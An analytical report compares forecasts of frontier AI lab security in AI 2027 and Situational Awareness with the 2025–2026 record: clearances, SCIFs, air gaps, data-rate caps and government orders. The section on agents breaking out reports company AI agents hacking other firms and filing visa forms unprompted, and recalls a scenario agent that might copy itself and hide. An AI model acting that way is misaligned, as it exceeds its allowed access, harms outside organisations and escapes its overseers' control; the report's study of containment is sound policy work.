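| Measure | In the scenarios | Probable time | What takes longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers at the lab | Within days of the theft in *AI 2027* | Weeks | Learning the company's systems |
| Clearances | Two months in *AI 2027* | Months for a few hundred people, years for a whole company | Background checks, especially on foreigners |
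| Work in SCIFs | 2028 in Dean's forecast | Months for a small team in existing rooms, a year or more for new buildings | Construction |
| Air gap | Aschenbrenner wants it early, and Dean expects it in 2028 | Weeks to disconnect, months or years to work well | Redesigning how the lab trains and uses models |

Officers could arrive quickly because the government already employs them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, notes that the Pentagon stations staff inside weapons contractors' factories to oversee the work as it happens. It recommends resident examiners for AI labs, like those at large banks and nuclear plants. An officer who doesn't know the code can check doors and badges from the start, but will need months to judge whether an unusual transfer inside the network is a theft.

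An ordinary government background check can take months or even years, according to AI Frontiers. Investigators review criminal and financial records, and may interview friends and relatives or use a polygraph. The two-month timeline in *AI 2027* looks possible only because the government hurries, few people still need access, and OpenBrain sidelines anyone whose case is slow. Harris and Harris want private firms to do the checks faster, using sources that government investigators often ignore. The task force would let people start work under extra safeguards before their checks are complete, which saves time but could give a spy a few months inside the lab.

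How long it takes to provide SCIFs depends on how many people need them. Nevo told AI Frontiers that SL5 rules would cover only the small groups working directly with the most advanced models, since most lab staff never need to read the weights. A few dozen people could perhaps use rooms that the government or its contractors already have. Some work in classified settings has begun on a small scale. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* describes agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in 2026, which let a government centre test their models in such settings.

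Nevo's answer deals better with protecting weights than with protecting secrets. A lab that also wanted to protect its methods would need far more of its staff to work behind shielded walls. The task force says the building rules should depend on whether a lab is guarding only against the theft of weights or also against sabotage and the theft of methods.

An air gap is the quickest measure to start, because the lab only has to disconnect a data centre, but it may take the longest to get right. The lab still needs new training data and software afterwards, and the draft standard requires it to hold all of that in a separate area until automated checks, and sometimes people, have approved it. Those checks can't reliably spot text that an attacker has written to corrupt a model, which the task force calls an unsolved research problem. Thiergart doesn't know whether a lab could keep selling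 access to its models at SL5, so a company might have to isolate its best model and sell weaker ones.

The standard allows the isolated network to link several sites, but the weights must stay inside "weight enclaves", each in a single building. No network may connect two enclaves directly, and large transfers must travel on encrypted drives. OpenBrain's data centres, which operate as one across the country, would break that rule. The task force admits that training across several sites might become infeasible. It suggests one speculative solution, in which sites do reinforcement learning separately and courier their updates to each other once a day.

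The task force might relax the rule if two or more encryption devices in series could protect a long-distance link. Harris and Harris heard from former hackers that even private fibre-optic cables between data centres are vulnerable to state attacks. In December 2026 the NSA said that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The agency and other officials said the risk was not immediate or widespread.

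The task force also wants hardware to cap how fast data can leave an enclave. RAND's strongest attacker can spend years on one operation, so the cap would have to be low. At about 100 kilobytes a second, a 10-terabyte file would take three years to copy. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4. If each sent out one six-byte word a second, together they would send 1.8 megabytes a second, about 17 times that cap. The task force suggests removing the models' reasoning from what they send out, or combining results inside the enclave. A lab with this cap could protect its weights, but it would have to reorganise its automated research around the limit.

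### How far a lab could get in a year

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah notes that Reuters couldn't verify this. If the report is right, and the estimate that Harris and Harris heard for SL4 still holds, a crash programme starting that month would reach SL4 in the second half of 2028. In Dean's scenario, the leading American lab is at WSL5 by December 2027. The Institute for Security and Technology, which houses the task force, thinks that without a change of course labs probably won't reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research.

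Dean could reply that his test is easier. WSL5 counts only thefts finished within two months, so a lab could get much of the way there in weeks by closing connections and cutting access. His scenario also has AIs that write and check code far faster than people, so OpenBrain might finish the software part of Nevo's programme in months. AI might also shorten chip design, but it would do less to speed up work at a chip factory or building site, or the delivery of a transformer. A lab that relied on AI to rebuild its defences would also have to trust the AI.

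The engineers support Aschenbrenner on lead time. Building such security in twelve months seems plausible for a lab that began preparing around 2025, and perhaps for one that only needs to stop thieves from sending a large file over a network. Twelve months is too short for a lab like OpenBrain, which reached SL3 in 2026 and made no visible preparations for anything higher.

The difference would matter most against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. With outside connections closed, an intelligence service with a thousand specialists would turn to tampering with chips, tapping cables, picking up signals through the walls and recruiting staff. Defences against those methods take years to build, except for vetting a few hundred people.

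## What the scenarios implied for 2025 and 2026, and what happened

Most of the events in these scenarios fall in 2027 or later, but each text also implies something about lab security in 2025 and 2026. As of 4 December 2026, the public record for those years is patchy, because companies rarely describe their defences in detail and governments classify much of their work with the companies. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of a new process between the White House and AI companies were confidential.

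### What the texts placed before 2027

In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the government does little about OpenBrain's security before 2027. The company assures officials in late 2025 that Agent-1 will refuse malicious requests, and the government's only later step in that period is a defence contract in late 2026. Dean was more pessimistic about keeping secrets and expected little change to office or staff security through 2026.

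In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner warned of leaks within 12 to 24 months, which points to the year from June 2025 to June 2026. He also wanted the labs to tighten security in cooperation with the government over the same period. In the section *IV. The Project*, the mood in Washington darkens only around 2026/27, and a national project is under way by 2028.

The table sets these dates, and those of the shorter stories, beside the record.

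| Text | Date | What it implied | Record to 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Early 2026 | Leading lab at SL2 | Matches outside estimates, though no inspector has checked |
| *AI 2027* | Mid-2026 | Leading lab at SL3 | A December press report put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 |
| *AI 2027* | Late 2026 | Defense contract | The Pentagon was buying from labs by mid-2025 |
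| *AI 2027* | Before 2027 | No required clearances or officials on site | No public sign of either |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2025 to June 2026 | Key breakthroughs leak to China | No public proof, though staff described weak protection |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 to 2026 | Growing cooperation with government | Voluntary testing, and a June 2026 directive on lab security |
| Aschenbrenner | 2026/27 | Sombre mood in Washington | Mixed, with worried officials and a dismissive President |
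| Clymer | December 2025 | NSA and Cyber Command help guard weights | No public sign by then |
| Jurkovic | Late 2026 | A lockdown close to nationalisation | Had not happened |
| Zweibelson | Late 2026 | New rules and nonproliferation agreements | A voluntary accord between companies and the White House |

### The Pentagon was an early customer

The original text of *AI 2027* had the Department of Defense start contracting for AI in late 2026. In June 2025, two months after the story appeared and about a year and a half ahead of its timeline, the department announced an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. It was an Other Transaction Authority agreement, the same type as in the scenario, which Kokotajlo and colleagues had chosen only to be concrete. Anthropic also signed a $200 million contract, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, and its Claude became the first AI model authorised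 for use on classified networks. These early contracts probably explain why the current text of *AI 2027* has the department scaling up its contracting in late 2026 instead of starting it.

In *AI 2027*, officials later add security terms to the contract, beginning in February 2027. Congress began something similar in December 2025, when the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 became law. The act directs the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys, covering insiders, theft, tampering and the supply chain, and to put them into its procurement rules. In the scenario, Congress does nothing about OpenBrain until October 2027.

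A procurement rule covers every company that sells AI to the military, so it addresses Aschenbrenner's commons problem better than OpenBrain's contract does. But a company can escape the rule by not selling to the Pentagon, and the rule might not cover a model that a lab keeps for its own research. In November 2026 *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* still criticized the lack of AI equivalents to the procurement standards, safety reviews and independent tests that a new weapon must pass.

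In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had already told defence, homeland security, commerce and intelligence officials to work with leading AI developers to protect their technology from hackers and insiders. It also called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Aschenbrenner had asked for this sort of cooperation a year earlier, but the plan did not require companies to accept it.

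### Two documents in June 2026

Washington's next big step came from worry about what models could do. In spring 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell reportedly held emergency briefings with Wall Street executives about the cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. In May, President Trump withdrew a first draft of an executive order, partly because he disliked its longer review window. He signed a softer version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

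Under the order, the NSA develops classified tests of a model's hacking ability, and its director then decides whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Companies can decline, and a separate clause rules out mandatory licensing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*.

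In *AI 2027*, officials depend on OpenBrain for nearly everything they know about its models. A working NSA review would give officials their own evidence on hacking, but not on whether a model obeys its makers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA would both write the standard and judge models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

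The government's civilian testers were in worse shape. *AI 2027* gives the US AI Safety Institute five places in the silo. The real institute has changed its name twice and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the US institute had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

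The June order does little to guard the labs themselves. Its stated policy includes protecting American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries" (Federal Register, 2026). But the insider risk and cybersecurity terms that Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) describes are conditions on the government's access, and they protect a company's model while officials have it. There is some reason for these protections, because a government that collects details of many companies' models becomes an attractive target itself, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

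Three days later Trump signed a second document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which is much closer to Clymer's story. It directs the secretaries of defense and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support. In Clymer's story, the NSA is at work about six months earlier. That date could still be right, since an NSA team at a lab might well be secret, but there is no public evidence of one before June 2026.

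Both documents formally leave the companies free to refuse. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm Ropes & Gray, warned that the review windows and the list of trusted partners "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". A company that wants government business or good relations with regulators may find it hard to be the only one that declines.

The government also compelled a lab to act, which *AI 2027* doesn't depict before 2027. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. This appears to be the same episode as the Commerce Department's reported order to cut off non-US citizens' access, which the government later relaxed. Alarm about the model's abilities was enough to prompt a binding order, without a theft or an intelligence explosion.

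That order restricted who could use the model. It would have changed the lab's security only by accident, by shutting out the foreign researchers who worked on it. In the story, officials impose a similar exclusion through clearances in May 2027, after months of trying to protect OpenBrain from spies. In reality the exclusion of foreigners came first, without a public programme for vetting staff. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) proposed in July that labs vet people according to the risk each job carries, so that they could keep hiring from abroad.

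### How well the labs guarded themselves

If the December press report is accurate, Kokotajlo and colleagues' estimate of SL3 by mid-2026 was roughly right. Dean's end-of-year figure of 3.3 for the protection of weights looks slightly high compared with the report's "at or just below SL3". But the difference means little, because Dean's scale differs from RAND's and neither he nor the press has inspected a lab.

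Anthropic began limiting outgoing data sooner than in either text's timeline. In May 2025 it announced that it had applied its ASL-3 security standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale and doesn't correspond exactly to SL3. The measures included early limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Dean expected such limits in 2026, and OpenBrain still lacks them in February 2027. Anthropic didn't claim that its standard would stop a state that specifically targeted it. Outsiders also can't tell how long a theft would take, because they don't have a figure for the limit.

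Secrets seem to have fared as badly as Dean predicted. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, in The Indian Express, cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices who said that anyone with access to its code could see the technical details of many company projects. Staff had been complaining since before late 2022, and some came to think that managers cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, who left OpenAI's research staff in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states.

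Most of these witnesses are anonymous, and those who have left may not know what has changed since. Still, their account closely matches the tragedy of the commons Aschenbrenner describes, and OpenBrain's managers in early 2026 have much the same priorities.

One person told The Indian Express that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. The change came a month after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into another company, though the newspaper doesn't say that the break-in prompted it. OpenBrain's executives also act without waiting for an order, but out of fear of Chinese theft.

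### Did the breakthroughs leak?

Nobody has shown publicly that China stole a key method between June 2025 and June 2026. A successful theft would leave little trace, so Aschenbrenner's forecast is almost impossible to refute. It is easier to check whether American labs kept secret the methods he worried about.

Aschenbrenner had expected reinforcement learning to be one way past the shortage of training data. Later in 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* credits him with seeing that kind of model coming. DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, in January 2025. Kokotajlo and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek was further behind OpenAI than the release dates suggest, because OpenAI probably had a similar system for months before it launched o1.

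If DeepSeek worked out the method by itself, better security at OpenAI would have made little difference. If a spy helped, the leak came before Aschenbrenner's window opened. Either way, the American lead in this method lasted months, whereas he had hoped secrecy could keep American labs years ahead. This is only one method, and later ones may have been harder to copy.

In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, according to Mint. The verdict falls within the period Aschenbrenner's forecast covers, but his essay had already mentioned the arrest and dated the theft to 2022 and 2023. The conviction therefore confirms the security weakness he described and doesn't count as a successful prediction.

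On 30 September 2026, three months after the window closed, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer the company had employed since July 2025, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the allegations, which no court had yet tested.

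The recorder had been in the room for about two days. According to the complaint, he had no right to attend meetings there, where people often discussed proprietary research and the company's dealings with government. The Indian Express reports that he had used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers, and that a Saudi royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture.

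The alleged method is crude but well suited to secrets. An hour of conversation at an ordinary pace is about 9,000 words, or roughly 50 kilobytes of text. Dean's test for secrets is based on a single kilobyte, so a few sentences from the right meeting could be enough.

The case doesn't fit very well with how the scenarios depict spies. They all focus on spying for China, and Dean's tables of compromised staff include only people working for the opposing side in a two-country race. Even the last spy in *AI 2027*, who is not a Chinese national, passes secrets to Beijing. A lab that concentrated on Chinese recruitment might have paid little attention to an engineer with contacts in a friendly country.

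Officials responded to Chinese spies much as Aschenbrenner had predicted, at least in what they said. Kash Patel, the FBI director, called protecting American AI "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, spoke of the race for superintelligence as a matter of national security. An advocacy group, Humans First, demanded closer scrutiny of foreign nationals at AI companies. By early December, no public rule on vetting or access had followed.

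Washington has loosened its chip controls, contrary to what the scenarios implied. Aschenbrenner assumed that a government which grasped the importance of AGI would guard the American lead from every side, and *AI 2027* has it tighten export controls as the race intensifies. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200-class chips to China in return for a 25 per cent charge. The administration had also scrapped a broader set of chip rules that May. The blog's scorecard, which runs to May 2026, records no merger of the labs, no trillions of dollars from Congress and no use of the Defense Production Act to create a project.

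The blog counts the growth of defence contracting as a partial success for Aschenbrenner. Trump's executive order of November 2025 on the Genesis Mission, which uses the Department of Energy's laboratories to speed up science with AI, also borrowed the language of the Manhattan Project. The blog accepts that Aschenbrenner was right about the rhetoric, but finds that the national project he forecast did not form.

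### When the agents broke out

The events that most alarmed the public in 2026 involved AI companies' own agents, not foreign spies. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face. Anthropic also reported that its agents had got into other companies' systems. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August.

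An agent that can fill in a form on a government website has internet access, so some of the labs' testing was far from the isolated networks in Aschenbrenner's list. An air gap would have contained these agents. All the security writers want air gaps as a protection against theft, and the incidents add containment as another reason for them.

On 29 September several AI companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that Trump called "morally binding". According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to work with independent auditors who would check whether their systems behave as intended, and to try to ensure that their tools don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

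Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Clayton in charge. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They have 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. Clayton has said that the group is considering mandatory incident reporting, and that a company whose product hacks a website is responsible for the harm. He also said officials had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and stop it happening again.

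Aschenbrenner had named "autonomously hacking critical systems" among the first terrifying demonstrations that might bring the government in. The 2026 incidents partly fit that description. As far as the companies have said, the agents acted without instructions to attack outsiders, but the incidents involved a code-hosting company and a visa form rather than critical systems such as power stations. Officials responded with a task force and a promise of auditors, a much smaller effort than a project on the scale of the atomic bomb.

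Events fit *AI 2027* more closely, but they match a part of the story set later. By July 2026, real agents had broken into other companies' systems, and the public heard about it. In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team finds about six months later that Agent-2 might be able to do this. Agent-2 might also be able to copy itself and hide, which is harder. The real political reaction resembles a mild version of the scandal that leads to the Oversight Committee in October 2027.

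In *AI 2027*, the theft of model weights comes first and the scandal follows eight months later. In 2026 there was a scandal, but no theft of weights came to light. Most of the official effort then went into incident reports, audits and liability for damage, and little went into keeping spies out. This supports the idea that the scenario's Oversight Committee would probably have been created even without the theft, although the real auditors have no vote on what a company does next.

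Trump's disbelief also lasted longer than Aschenbrenner's comparison with Covid suggests. Hindustan Times reports that he had called warnings about AI a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for raising concerns. He created a task force anyway, and described its purpose as keeping America in the lead. None of the scenarios considers that a President might take steps toward oversight without being persuaded that the danger is real.

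### How the writers graded themselves

The AI Futures Project checked the 2025 part of *AI 2027* early in 2026. It estimated that the quantities it could measure had progressed at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on track. The team had already said in November 2025 that its median dates for AGI were later than 2027. It has not changed the dates of events in the published story.

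That grade covers AI progress and is little guide to state control, because the government does nothing to OpenBrain in the 2025 chapters. AI advanced more slowly than in the story, but the Pentagon signed its contracts earlier, Congress ordered security rules earlier, and the government imposed a binding restriction on a lab earlier. Officials seem to have acted on weaker evidence than Kokotajlo and colleagues thought they would need.

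There is still little sign of clearances or on-site personnel, as *AI 2027* predicted, but this is weak evidence for the scenario. Someone who thought AGI was decades away, and that Washington would never vet a lab's researchers, would have predicted the same for 2025 and 2026. The record counts more clearly against Jurkovic's lockdown, which had four weeks left to happen. Aschenbrenner's project has until the end of 2028.

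The security claims that make *AI 2027* distinctive, from the government's response to the theft of Agent-2 to top-level protection of the weights, all fall after this date. *AI 2027* sets the first of them in February 2027, the month the Super Intelligence Force must report.
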